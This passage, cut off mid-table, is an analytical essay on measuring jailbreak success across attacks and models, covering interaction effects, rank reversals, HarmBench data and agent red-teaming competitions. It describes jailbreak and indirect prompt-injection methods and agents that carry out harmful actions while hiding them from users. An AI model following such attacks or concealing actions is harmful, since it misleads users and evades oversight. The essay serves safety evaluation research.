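# Attack-by-model interaction and rank reversal in safety evaluations

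## Attack-by-model tables, interaction and crossover

Large language models answer written requests, but their developers train them to refuse some, such as requests for help with fraud or malware. Many developers also put filters around the model. People still find ways to word or wrap a forbidden request so that the model complies, and these methods are called jailbreaks. Red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses before malicious users do, try many jailbreaks and report how often each one works.

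When a study runs several attacks on several models, the results form a table with attacks along one side and models along the other. The best attack on one model is often a poor one on another, and the model that looks safest under one attack can look weakest under the next. Researchers disagree about how to interpret these reversals. Some think robustness is a general property of a model and the reversals are exceptions. Others think a vulnerability belongs to a particular pairing of attack and model. Still others suspect that many of the reversals come from how testers produce the numbers. To judge between these views, readers need to know what a number in the table represents and how to tell a reversal from an ordinary difference in strength.

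### What one cell holds

An attack is a method for getting a model to do what its safety training or policy forbids. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a method that takes a model, a set of harmful requests and a judge of success, and uses them to build a set of transformations that turn plain requests into disguised ones. The model used to build the transformations may be the target itself or another model. If it is another model, the attacker reuses the finished prompts on the target, which makes it a transfer attack. Each attack name in the table therefore refers to a procedure, and two targets tested with the same attack may be given entirely different prompts.

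Attacks are also distinct from harms. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), the current benchmark of the testing consortium MLCommons, classifies violent crime as a hazard and role-play as an attack. In this scheme, one attack can be used with any hazard.

The target is everything the attack runs against, meaning the model, its system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), its filters and its settings. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) found that one setting alone, the permitted response length, could change measured attack success by up to 30 percent when success was judged by the word-matching rules of earlier studies. They fixed the length at 512 tokens, or word fragments, for every model.

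A judge decides whether each response counts as a success. The judge can be a person, a rule that looks for certain phrases, or another model. Mazeika and colleagues count a clear attempt as a success, so a harmful program counts even if it would not run. Maple and colleagues score how far a response treats the harm as acceptable and how far it helps someone carry it out. For most hazards, they count a violation when either score reaches the top of its scale.

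The attack success rate, or ASR, is then a plain fraction:

ASR = responses the judge counts as successes ÷ all responses judged

The fraction depends on the attempt budget, which is the number of responses an attack may get from the target for each request. An attack that can try many times and keep its best result will score higher than the same attack limited to a single attempt.

A measured ASR describes the results for a particular set of requests, target and settings. Chouldechova and colleagues treat it as an estimate of the probability that the attack succeeds on a request from the whole population the tester cares about, under stated conditions and by a stated criterion. An ASR alone also doesn't show how much the attack added. In the MLCommons benchmark, the models gave violating responses to 11.08 percent of the plain requests and 18.65 percent of the disguised ones, so much of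 the second rate was present without the attack.

### The additive model and its leftover

Write y(a, t) for the ASR of attack a on target t. The simplest account of a table is that some attacks are stronger than others, some targets are weaker than others, and nothing else matters. Statisticians write this as a sum, with a last term for whatever the simple account misses:

y(a, t) = μ + α(a) + β(t) + γ(a, t)

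Here μ is the average of the whole table. The main effect of an attack, α(a), is the distance of that attack's average from μ, and β(t) is the corresponding distance for the target. The interaction γ(a, t) is what remains in the cell. To find it, subtract the attack's average and the target's average from the cell, and add the overall average back, because the two subtractions have removed it once too often:

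γ(a, t) = y(a, t) − average of attack a − average of target t + μ

A positive γ means that the attack did better on this target than expected from the attack's general strength and the target's general weakness. These residuals sum to zero along every row and column. With only one measurement per cell, they also include random error, so a residual is evidence of interaction but not proof. All the terms depend on which attacks and targets are in the table, because removing one changes the averages.

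The model gives an exact condition for a change of order. On target t the gap between two attacks A and B is

[α(A) − α(B)] + [γ(A, t) − γ(B, t)]

The difference in main effects between attacks A and B is the same for every target, but the difference in interaction varies. Without interaction, A leads B by the same margin on every target, so one target is enough to rank them. The ranking changes between targets when the difference in interaction is large enough to reverse the difference in main effects on one target but not on another.

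Publishing only averages hides γ. Maple and colleagues test eleven attacks on eight models with freely downloadable weights. They report a score for each model and an average for each category of attack: 35.7 percent for role-play and templates, 32.8 percent for wrappers that ask for a structured output, and between 12.0 and 14.9 percent for encodings, direct overrides and small perturbations of the text. They withhold the cells, meaning each model's results under each category, until they can attach margins of error. This is defensible because their automated judge wrongly flags 37.9 percent of safe responses, but readers can't tell whether role-play ranks first on all eight models or has a high average because of a few.

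### Changes of size and changes of order

Plant breeders have long used this kind of table. A variety that yields well in one field may yield poorly in the next, so breeders grow the same set of varieties at several places or in several years, in a multi-environment trial. Each variety being compared is an entry, and the field or season is the environment. The review *Stability Indices to Deciphering the Genotype-by-Environment Interaction (GEI) Effect* (Pour-Aboughadareh, Khalili and colleagues, 2022) lists more than thirty statistics for such trials, the oldest from 1917. Several start from the residual γ above, with yield in place of ASR.

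The same review distinguishes non-crossover interactions, in which the gaps between varieties widen or narrow from field to field but the ranking stays the same, from crossover interactions, in which the ranking changes. *GWAS revealed effect of genotype × environment interactions for grain yield*, a genetic study of Nebraska winter wheat, reports an extreme case of crossover from a 2017 trial in which a different line came first at each of nine locations.

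*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) gives an example of a non-crossover interaction between attacks, from tests of three Anthropic models. Two of the attack families, tree search and persuasion, ran at full scale against all three models on the same 7,826 harmful requests. Tree search uses an attacker model that repeatedly rewrites its prompts based on the target's responses, while persuasion rewords each request once, without feedback.

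| ASR, % | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.52 | 5.02 | 8.75 |
| Persuasion | 3.00 | 0.42 | 7.63 |
| Gap | 5.52 | 4.60 | 1.12 |

The gap between the two attacks on Fable 5.1 is about a fifth of the gap on Opus 4.8, which is plainly an interaction. Tree search still leads on every model, because its average lead is 3.7 points and the largest drop below that average, on Fable 5.1, is only 2.6 points. The three models also rank the same under both attacks. Franco used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1, so some of the narrowing may be due to the attacker rather than the target.

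Breeders care about the distinction because it determines how much testing they need. *Genetic Dissection of Phosphorus Use Efficiency and Genotype-by-Environment Interaction in Maize* states that testing in a few representative environments is enough when gaps stay equal, widen or narrow, because the ranking holds. If the lines cross, breeders have to test in every environment they are breeding for.

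A crossover can still be trivial in size. *Assessing the Impact of Yield Plasticity on Hybrid Performance in Maize* fits a line to each hybrid's yields in 31 environments and predicts that 14.6 percent of pairs swap places between the poorest environment and the best. The two hybrids differed by more than 0.63 tonnes per hectare in the best environment in only about a third of those swaps. The same caution applies to rank reversals between attacks that are half a point apart.

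### Two readings of one table

In a crop trial it is obvious which side holds the entries. In an attack-by-model table either side can.

A red-teamer with a strong new attack wants to know whether it will also be strong against models nobody has tried it on. In that case, the attacks are the entries and the models are the environments. Someone choosing between two models wants to know whether the safer one stays safer when the attacker changes methods, so the models are the entries and the attacks are the environments. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), which tests 30 attacks on 10 models, calls these the attack-centric and model-centric views. Reversals also occur in the model-centric view. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) moved one injected text between two places in an AI agent's input, and 35 of 78 pairs of models changed order.

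The residuals are the same whether a table is used to rank attacks or models, since there is one for each cell, but crossover can occur in one ranking and not the other. Suppose attack A succeeds on 60 percent of requests against model X and 20 percent against model Y, while attack B succeeds on 50 percent and 30 percent. The attacks change rank, because A is stronger against X and B is stronger against Y, but Y is the safer model under both attacks. A red-teamer comparing the attacks has a reversal to explain, while a buyer comparing the models does not. A claim that a table shows rank reversals is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether the attacks or the models change rank.

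### HarmBench

Before 2024, there were hardly any attack-by-model tables. Papers on automated red teaming each tested a few attack-model pairs, and Mazeika and colleagues counted at least nine different evaluation setups among them, with comparisons that rarely overlapped. HarmBench tested 18 attack methods on 33 models with the same harmful requests, response length and judges. Not every attack ran on every model, because some need access to a model's internals, which companies don't give for closed models. The models are now old, but the table is large, public and still convenient for showing how the arithmetic works.

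HarmBench's best-known finding is that every attack had a low attack success rate (ASR) on at least one model, and no model was robust to every attack. The claim about models fits open-weight models better than closed ones. No attack tested on Anthropic's Claude 2 had an ASR above 4.8 percent. But Mazeika and colleagues could run only eight of the sixteen text methods against it, and they could not switch off the filters in Anthropic's interface, so the low figures cover only those methods and measure the model and its filters together.

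Mazeika and colleagues also found that ASR was highly stable within model families and highly variable between them. GCG, which uses a model's internals to search for a string of tokens to append to the request, reached 32.5, 30.0 and 37.5 percent on the Llama 2 Chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and 65.5 and 67.0 percent on the two Vicuna models. AutoDAN, which starts from handwritten jailbreak prompts and evolves them with a genetic algorithm, reached 0.5, 0.8 and 2.8 percent on the three Llama models, and 66.0 and 65.5 percent on the Vicunas. Models in the same family therefore resemble each other in their pattern across attacks as well as in their average ASR. Size had no visible effect on robustness within families. Shared ancestry doesn't explain the pattern either, because the Vicuna models tested are fine-tuned versions of Llama 2. The two families differ in their later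 training, and Mazeika and colleagues conclude that training data and methods matter far more than size.

The table has crossovers even between two versions of the same attack, GCG. On Llama 2 7B Chat, running GCG directly on the target model succeeded on 32.5 percent of requests, compared with 19.7 percent for a transfer version built on several Llama 2 and Vicuna models. On Orca 2 7B, the transfer version succeeded more often, at 60.1 percent compared with 46.0 percent for the direct version.

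### A worked example

Nine cells from HarmBench's results for all 400 text requests are enough to follow the whole calculation. The three attacks are GCG, AutoDAN and TAP, which is a tree search of the kind Franco used. The third model is a version of Zephyr 7B that Mazeika and colleagues trained with their own defence, R2D2.

| ASR, % | GCG | TAP | AutoDAN | Model average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
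| Llama 2 7B Chat | 32.5 | 9.3 | 0.5 | 14.1 |
| Vicuna 7B | 65.5 | 51.0 | 66.0 | 60.8 |
| Zephyr 7B with R2D2 | 5.5 | 60.8 | 17.0 | 27.8 |
| Attack average | 34.5 | 40.4 | 27.8 | 34.2 |

The strongest attack is GCG on Llama, AutoDAN on Vicuna, and TAP on the R2D2 model. On average, TAP ranks first, GCG second, and AutoDAN third, but none of the three models shows that order. The strongest attack on Vicuna is uncertain, since AutoDAN leads GCG there by only half a point, or 2 requests out of 400. The differences between GCG and TAP are much larger, with GCG leading TAP by 23.2 points on Llama and trailing it by 55.3 on the R2D2 model.

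Llama is safer than Vicuna under all three attacks, but the R2D2 model is the safest of the three under GCG and the least safe under TAP. Two of the three pairs of models therefore change order depending on the attack. Every pair of attacks also changes order across models.

Now take out the averages. The cell for GCG on the R2D2 model holds 5.5. Its model average is 27.8, its attack average 34.5 and the overall average 34.2, so from main effects alone one would expect 27.8 + 34.5 − 34.2, or 28.0 before rounding. The residual is 5.5 − 28.0 = −22.5. The same steps for the other cells give:

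| Interaction, points | GCG | TAP | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | +18.1 | −10.9 | −7.2 |
| Vicuna 7B | +4.4 | −16.0 | +11.6 |
| Zephyr 7B with R2D2 | −22.5 | +26.9 | −4.4 |

These residuals show how a crossover arises. GCG's main effect is 5.9 points lower than TAP's. The interaction favours GCG by 29.1 points on Llama and 20.4 on Vicuna, so GCG leads by 23.2 and 14.5 points on those models. Between Llama and Vicuna, the interaction changes only the size of GCG's lead. On R2D2 it favours TAP by 49.4 points, which reverses the ranking and puts TAP about 55 points ahead.

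The squared distances of the cells from the overall average add up to about 5,859. This total splits exactly into a part for each term of the model, so we can see how much of it is interaction.

| Source | Sum of squares | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 3,464 | 59.1% |
| Attacks | 236 | 4.0% |
| Interaction | 2,159 | 36.8% |

Which model one attacks matters most. Which attack one uses matters very little on average, and a great deal once the model is known.

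Most of this, including the large residuals, arises because R2D2 trains the model against only one of the attacks in the table, GCG. R2D2 is a form of adversarial training in which GCG keeps producing new attack prompts as the model learns, and the training pushes the model to refuse them. Ordinary Zephyr 7B, without this training, scored 69.5 percent under GCG, 66.5 under TAP and 75.0 under AutoDAN. With R2D2, the GCG score fell by 64 points and the AutoDAN score by 58, but the TAP score fell by less than 6. Mazeika and colleagues note that the defence helped less against attacks unlike the one it trained on, and they suggest training on several different attacks at once.

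The nine cells were chosen to show crossover, so they can't be used to estimate how common it is. HarmBench has results for GCG, TAP and AutoDAN on 19 open models. GCG is the strongest of the three on nine models, AutoDAN on another nine, and TAP only on the R2D2 model. Over all 19, the same calculation assigns 80.5 percent of the sum of squares to models, 0.4 percent to attacks and 19.1 percent to interaction, about half the interaction share in the small table. The R2D2 model alone supplies about 41 percent of the interaction, and the three Llama 2 models supply another 31 percent. All four were trained against attacks, but that may not explain their large share, because the developers of the two Baichuan 2 models also used red teaming in their safety training, and those models contribute about 1 percent.

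## The view that robustness is a general property of a model

Among HarmBench's 19 open models, differences between models made up four fifths of the variation. Someone who thinks robustness is a general property of a model would take those models as typical and attribute much of the interaction to a few specially trained models. On this view, β(t) in the additive model is large and γ(a, t) is small, so reversals happen mostly between models or attacks with close averages.

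If robustness is a general property of a model, any reasonable attack should rank models in roughly the same order. A few attacks would then be enough to rank them, and a few probes could predict a new model's ASR. An attack that breaks the most robust model should also work on most of the others. The stability of HarmBench's results within model families fits this view. The researchers cited below provide evidence for it, but several report exceptions in the same papers, and they don't necessarily accept all of it.

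### Two public competitions

The largest body of evidence comes from two public competitions run by the security company Gray Swan AI. Participants attacked agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email, a browser or a code editor.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the first competition, held in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 simulated deployments. In one deployment, the agent was a medical clerk with access to 100 patients' records, and the attacker had to make it disclose another patient's data. Participants did not know which model they were attacking. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, including at least one against each model in each scenario.

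Zou and colleagues then tried attacks designed for one model on each of the others. Attacks that worked on robust models tended to work on weaker ones too. Models from the same developer, such as Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, had similar weaknesses, and attacks designed for many other models worked on the least robust ones. Zou and colleagues take this as a sign that models share vulnerabilities, which would mean that different AI systems could fail together. A selection of 4,700 successful attacks also worked on models that had not been included, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

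One template, in which the attacker changes only the harmful request, succeeded in 58, 50 and 45 percent of scenarios on three Gemini models, and in 33 percent on two models from other developers. Even so, Zou and colleagues describe most of the attacks as closely tailored to one scenario and one model. The highest rates in the heatmap are also on the diagonal, where each attack is tested on the model it was designed for. Selection explains part of this pattern, since the comparison included only attacks that had already worked on the model they were designed for.

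The second competition dealt only with indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email or a web page. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 271,588 distinct attempts by 464 participants against 13 models in 41 scenarios. In most scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action and showed no sign of it in its answer to the user. ASR ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the order of the models stayed largely the same throughout the competition.

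Dziemian and colleagues tested 2,679 of the successful attacks again on every model. The 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked between 44 and 81 percent of the time on every other model. Attacks that had broken GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 worked more than 10 percent of the time on every model except Opus 4.5, where they worked 1 to 5 percent of the time. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked 1 percent of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but worked 25 to 64 percent of the time on other weak models.

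This is close to what we would expect if attacks and models did not interact. A strong attack would then beat weak and robust models alike, while a weak attack would beat only the weak ones. Dziemian and colleagues also found that one participant had written 63 nearly identical attacks, which together worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Their shared template presents the conversation as a simulation with its own controls.

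Participants could watch a strategy succeed on one model and then adapt it for others, and Dziemian and colleagues point out that this may inflate the apparent transfer. The evidence from Opus 4.5 also rests on few attacks from few scenarios. Participants broke Opus 4.5 in only 13 of the 37 scenarios that count toward the published rates, and those may be the scenarios in which every model is easy to break. If so, part of the 44 to 81 percent reflects easy scenarios rather than strong attacks.

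Dziemian and colleagues also released 95 attacks that worked on Qwen3 VL but on no closed model. These rule out the idea that any attack that breaks one model breaks them all. But they are not crossovers, because the general view also predicts that a weak attack will beat only a weak model. The count also doesn't measure how common such attacks are, because the set includes only attacks that failed to transfer.

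### Agreement across requests and agreement across attacks

A tester can check whether a ranking of models is stable by keeping the attack and changing the harmful requests, or by keeping the requests and changing the attack. Agreement across attacks is evidence that the attack-by-model interaction, γ, is small. Agreement across requests shows only that the cells of the table are reproducible, because even a very large interaction would reappear with new requests.

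In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) provide the numbers for both comparisons. They allowed each attack ten attempts per request, on HarmBench and a second set of requests, JailbreakBench. The three attacks were GCG, PAIR and a collection of fixed templates. In PAIR, an attacker model keeps rewriting the request in response to the target's answers.

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 when they are identical, around 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The correlation between the models' ASR rankings on the two sets of requests was 0.96 under GCG, 0.99 under PAIR and 0.96 under the templates. This agreement is very high, although the two sets are not independent because some JailbreakBench requests come from HarmBench.

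To compare attacks, one has to set the HarmBench columns against each other. Nine models faced all three attacks, and their published success rates give these rank correlations:

| Attacks compared | All nine models | Without the two weakest |
|---|---|---|
| GCG and templates | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| PAIR and templates | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| GCG and PAIR | 0.71 | 0.38 |

The two weakest models are a base model with no further training and a very small Qwen2.5 model. Every attack succeeded against them on at least 99 percent of requests, so they take the same two places in every ranking and make the rankings appear to agree more than they do for the other five models. Seven models is a small sample, and the values in the right-hand column are rough.

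When the sum of squares for the same nine models is split as in the HarmBench example, models account for 68 percent, attacks for 18 percent and interaction for 14 percent. Main effects therefore describe the whole table well, but they are a poorer guide for choosing among the models that are at all hard to break. One group, three successive training stages of the Tulu 3 model, kept the same order under all three attacks, with the earliest stage the most robust.

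Ehghaghi and colleagues mainly studied how much computation an attacker needs to succeed on half of the requests. Going from the smallest Qwen2.5 model to one with 7 billion parameters increased the computation needed about twentyfold for GCG and less than threefold for the templates. The larger model is harder to break with either attack, but how much harder depends heavily on which attack is used.

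### Checks on an agent benchmark

In *Breaking Agent Backbones*, Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025) varied the attacks. Their b3 benchmark tests 34 models in ten simulated applications, each with three levels of defence. Players of an online game, each facing one of seven models, supplied 194,331 distinct attacks. The researchers reran every successful attack on all seven models and kept those with the highest average scores across the models for each application and level, 210 in total.

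The ranking stayed mostly the same with three times as many attacks, with equal numbers from each source model, or with models scored by the best attack on each scenario instead of the average. Leaving out attacks when scoring the model they came from changed nothing. The quality of the attacks made the most difference.

A harder check gave weaker agreement. Bazinska and colleagues wrote ten new scenarios and had a language model adapt the attacks to them. The new ranking correlated 0.75 with the original. When the language model adapted the attacks back to the original scenarios, the correlation was 0.57. They report that about 97 percent of random rankings would fall below 0.75 and about 90 percent below 0.57. With 34 models, though, almost no random ranking would reach 0.57. The percentages are what one would expect from a comparison of about seven models, and with so few models a correlation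 of 0.57 is weak evidence that the rankings agree.

The design also favours agreement between attacks. An attack that works very well on one model and badly on the other six is the kind that produces crossovers, but its low average makes it unlikely to be among the final 210. Averaging also hides interaction. If the attacks are a random sample and the interaction has variance σ² across attacks, it adds only σ²/n to the variance of a model's average over n attacks. The benchmark runs 21 attacks on each scenario, so individual attacks could give very different rankings while the averages barely changed. A stable ranking from many attacks therefore doesn't show that a few attacks would have given the same ranking.

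### The target against the testing apparatus

Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, asked how much of a safety score comes from the target and how much from the models used to test it. In their tool, an auditor model questions the target over several turns and a judge model grades the conversation. They varied all three and calculated a partial eta-squared for each, which is the factor's sum of squares divided by the total of that sum and the residual sum of squares. It was 0.52 for the target, 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the judge. Each figure has its own denominator, so they need not add up to 1. With a frontier model added as auditor and judge, the figures were 0.46, 0.39 and 0.18, in the same order.

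Target identity mattered most in both cases, which fits the general view. But Gautam and colleagues fitted only main effects, so any interaction between target and auditor was counted as unexplained variation. They also pooled ordinary models with copies whose refusals had been removed. These two groups differ much more than the models a buyer would normally compare, although the results were similar when each group was analyzed separately. The test used eight Norwegian scenarios and targets from a single model family.

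The auditor is the closest equivalent to an attack in this design. Gautam and colleagues found that changing it altered the comparison between targets, while changing the judge mostly shifted all the scores up or down together. Their result is good evidence that scores depend on the target, but it provides little evidence about whether different attacks would rank the targets in the same order.

### Why models might share weaknesses

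Developers train their models on overlapping data and by similar methods, so the models probably have something in common. Dziemian and colleagues suspect that shared features of instruction-following training explain why one template worked on nine models. A more specific proposal is that models learn to represent text internally in similar ways, and that a jailbreak exploits a flaw in these representations.

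In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested this on 20 open models. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, for a total of 10,329 prompts, and sampled ten responses to each prompt from every model. They measured a prompt's strength on the source model as the average judge score of that model's ten responses. They counted the prompt as successful on the target model if any of the target's ten responses scored at least half the maximum.

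To measure similarity, the researchers gave each model 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded its internal state at the end of each one. For each prompt, they found the 100 others with the closest internal states, then calculated how much two models' lists of neighbours overlapped. The more similar two models were, the better an attack prompt's strength on one predicted its success on the other. No pair of very similar models had weak transfer, while transfer between dissimilar models varied and was sometimes strong.

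They also changed the similarity directly, by training one model to imitate a target model's answers to 52,000 harmless requests. The training data included the imitator's own refusals of harmful requests. In one of three such pairs, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. Attacks built on the imitator then worked better on the target in all three pairs. This is stronger evidence than the correlation, because the training used none of the target's responses to harmful requests.

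The result is limited evidence that robustness is a general property. Each prompt combines a strategy with a request, so some of the agreement may come from requests that every model answers readily, whatever the strategy. Also, if attacks transfer between models because the models are similar, they should transfer more reliably within groups of similar models than between groups. The table would then still contain an attack-by-model interaction, patterned by group.

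A second proposed mechanism is the gap in capability between attacker and target. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, ran four attacks in which one language model writes prompts against another, across more than 600 pairs of attacker and target. They first trained the refusals out of the attacker models, so that an attacker's reluctance would not affect the results. They measured capability by the score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and fitted a line for each target:

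logit(ASR) = k × [logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)] + b

Here logit(p) is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), which stretches the range from 0 to 1 so that a straight line can fit the data. The typical line had k = 1.73 and b = −0.79, so an attacker with the same score as its target would succeed on about 31 percent of requests. The predicted success rate is 72 percent if the attacker's score is one logit unit higher than the target's, and 7 percent if it is one unit lower. More capable models were better attackers and, with some exceptions, harder targets.

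If one line held for all targets, this would be an additive model, with one main effect for the attacker's capability, another for the target's, and no interaction. Attackers would then rank the same on every target. But an "attacker" here is the model that writes the prompts, and for each attacker-target pair Panfilov and colleagues kept only the highest ASR among the four attacks. This removed the differences between attack methods before they fitted the line, so the curve can't show whether the methods rank the same on every target.

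Capability also does not seem to have made models robust in the competitions. Dziemian and colleagues found a weak correlation of −0.31 between ASR and scores on a test of graduate-level science, which could easily be due to chance with only 13 models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored about the same on that test, but their ASRs were 8.5 and 4.8 percent. The models could still have a general robustness that comes from training. Dziemian and colleagues think a model's family and training matter more than its capability.

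### Reversals the view has to explain away

Some reversals do little to undermine the view that robustness is general, because the models are close anyway or because the reversal may come from the task rather than the attack. In the second competition, attacks succeeded slightly less often against Sonnet 4.5 (1.0 percent) than against Haiku 4.5 (1.3 percent), while Bazinska and colleagues rank Haiku 4.5 ahead. They also found that the best and worst models change with the type of task. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the weakest model in the competition by a wide margin, but when Dziemian and colleagues reran the selected attacks, they succeeded against it 45 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for Qwen3 VL and 51 percent for Amazon's Nova 1 Premier. Much of Gemini's poor result in the competition came from scenarios in which the agent operates a computer through its screen.

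Reversals between attacks are harder to dismiss. Of the four attacks Panfilov and colleagues tested, PAIR and TAP did best overall, but the other two, persuasion and an attack that escalates over several turns, had higher success rates on the more robust targets. A red-teamer who chose an attack by its average success rate would therefore have the wrong one for the models that are hardest to break. Four early Llama models were also much more robust than their capability predicted. Panfilov and colleagues left them out when fitting the trend across targets, and suggest that safety training explains their robustness.

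Safety training is the natural explanation for exceptions, and the R2D2 model in HarmBench supports it. It works less well for the clearest reversal that Ehghaghi and colleagues report, between the ordinary Qwen3-4B and SafeRL, a version with extra safety training:

| ASR on HarmBench, % | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 98 | 86 |
| Qwen3-4B SafeRL | 67 | 75 | 83 |

The ordinary model is far safer than SafeRL under GCG but far less safe under PAIR. The margins of error are 2 points or less, and the same reversal appears on JailbreakBench. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute the reversal to SafeRL's extra training, which used attacks written in natural language, whereas GCG searches for strings of tokens that look nothing like them. That could explain why SafeRL gained no protection against GCG, but not why its ASR under GCG nearly doubled.

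The ordinary Qwen3-4B, which lacks the special training, departs from the general pattern more than SafeRL does. Its result is 25 points below what the main effects predict under GCG and 19 points above under PAIR, and it accounts for 56 percent of the interaction among the nine models. SafeRL's three results are all within about 6 points of the predictions.

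## The view that vulnerability belongs to the attack-model pair

On this view, interaction between attacks and models is the norm. An attack works by some mechanism, such as hiding the request in code or arguing for it politely, and a model resists the mechanisms that its training happened to cover. Success then depends on the match between the two, so a model's average over many attacks is a poor predictor of how it will respond to the next one. The ordinary Qwen3-4B departs further from the additive pattern than its specially trained version does, which counts against treating interaction as an exception.

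If this view is right, a model with a low average attack success rate should still be easy to break with some particular attack, and that attack should do poorly on some other model. Attacks that share a mechanism should also succeed and fail on the same models.

### Thirty attacks, ten targets, one judge

The main evidence for this view comes from *Jailbreak Foundry*, a system by Fang, Zheng and colleagues in which AI agents turn published jailbreak papers into working code. One agent writes a plan, a second writes the code and a third checks the code against the plan. The researchers reproduced 30 attacks with it and first ran each one in the setting of its original paper. Individual success rates differed from the published ones by −16 to +20 points, but the average difference was only +0.26. They then ran all 30 attacks on ten target models, using the same harmful requests (AdvBench)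 and the same judge (GPT-4o) for every test.

GPT-5.1 had an average attack success rate of 29.5 percent. Six attacks never succeeded against it, including TAP, which uses tree search, while an attack that interleaves the harmful task with another task succeeded 94 percent of the time. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, had a lower average of 9.13 percent and a rate of zero against half of the attacks, but it failed 82 percent of the time against an attack that makes the model decode a disguised request in several steps. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo was weak against every attack, with an average of 78.8 percent and no rate below 50. Fang and colleagues conclude that a model has a profile of vulnerabilities rather than a single robustness score that holds for all attacks.

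They also grouped the attacks by how they search for a working prompt. Feedback-driven attacks use the target's responses to revise the prompt. Sampling attacks produce many independent versions and stop when one works.

| Average ASR, % | Feedback-driven (6 attacks) | Sampling (5 attacks) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 71.5 | 45.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 26.8 | 50.9 |

Feedback-driven attacks outperform sampling by 26.5 points on GPT-4 but trail it by 24.1 on GPT-5.1. The models' safety ranking also reverses, with GPT-5.1 far safer than GPT-4 under feedback-driven attacks but slightly less safe under sampling. Fang and colleagues suggest that feedback helps only when the attacker can learn something useful from the target's refusals.

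Small samples probably don't explain gaps of this size. The full-sweep example on *Jailbreak Foundry*'s code page uses 50 requests, and nearly all the published cells are even percentages, which fits that number. With 50 requests, a rate near 50 percent has a margin of error of about 14 points, and averaging over five or six attacks reduces it.

A more serious weakness of the comparison is that the two groups differ in more than their search method. Three of the five sampling attacks scramble or encode the request. Five of the six feedback-driven attacks wrap the request in a story, role or document, and the sixth mixes several disguises. The developers also did not equalize the attempt budgets, because they ran each attack with the settings from its own paper.

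The reversal on GPT-5.1 also depends on very few attacks. The five sampling attacks average 50.9 percent, but two of them, variants of the interleaving attack from the same paper, reach 94 and 90 percent. The other three therefore average only 23.5 percent, slightly below the feedback-driven group. Sampling would have no advantage on GPT-5.1 without that paper, so the table is weak evidence about search methods in general.

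It is better evidence about particular attacks. The same arithmetic shows that the multi-step decoding attack scored at most about 71 percent on GPT-5.1, so the stronger interleaving variant beats it there by at least 23 points. On GPT-OSS-120B, the decoding attack scores 82 percent and the interleaving attack scores zero. This crossover is too large to attribute to chance, yet Fang and colleagues classify both attacks identically, as sampling attacks that obfuscate the request. Vulnerability here seems specific to something narrower than the mechanisms in their classification. A red-teamer who knew only that GPT-5.1 was weak against one attack of this type could not have predicted the result of the other.

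Some of the unevenness may reflect which models the attacks were developed on. For 28 of the 30 attacks, the published result that the developers tried to match was for GPT-4 or GPT-4o. If the original researchers tuned their attacks to these two older OpenAI models, the attacks may work better on them than on the other targets. However, the developers tried to match only one model's result per paper, so the original researchers may well have tried their attacks on other models too.

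### Three models from one developer

Franco's study for the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, compares newer and more similar targets and uses stricter judging. Franco counted an apparent success only if at least four of five judge models from different companies rated the response harmful.

The study's own table shows a higher rate for tree search than for persuasion on all three targets, although Franco writes that the strongest attack is not the same for every target. Only the size of the gap varies, and it is widest on Opus 4.8 in percentage points but on Fable 5 in log-odds. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 also faced two other attack families, and all four families rank in the same order on both models. Iterative refinement with PAIR, which was tested on only part of the requests, fell between tree search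 and persuasion, at 7.66 percent on Opus 4.8 and 4.70 percent on Fable 5. Fixed disguises such as encodings came last, at 0.17 and 0.04 percent.

The models differ much more in which harms they can be made to assist with. When Franco pooled the results of the two attacks, Opus 4.8 failed on 26.7 percent of requests about phishing and ransomware, while the two Fable models were at or near zero. Fable 5.1 failed on 45.6 percent of requests about psychological manipulation. Fable 5, the safest model overall, had the highest failure rate of the three on misinformation, at 21.7 percent.

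These results are a good reason to distrust a single score, but they show an interaction between models and requests. They would support the pairing of attacks with models only if the attacks changed the pattern. For that, one has to separate the attacks within each category:

| ASR, % | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime and economic harm, tree search | 11.5 | 2.9 | 11.3 |
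| Crime and economic harm, persuasion | 4.9 | 0.5 | 15.7 |
| Child safety, tree search | 18.6 | 10.2 | 5.5 |
| Child safety, persuasion | 2.9 | 0.1 | 4.6 |
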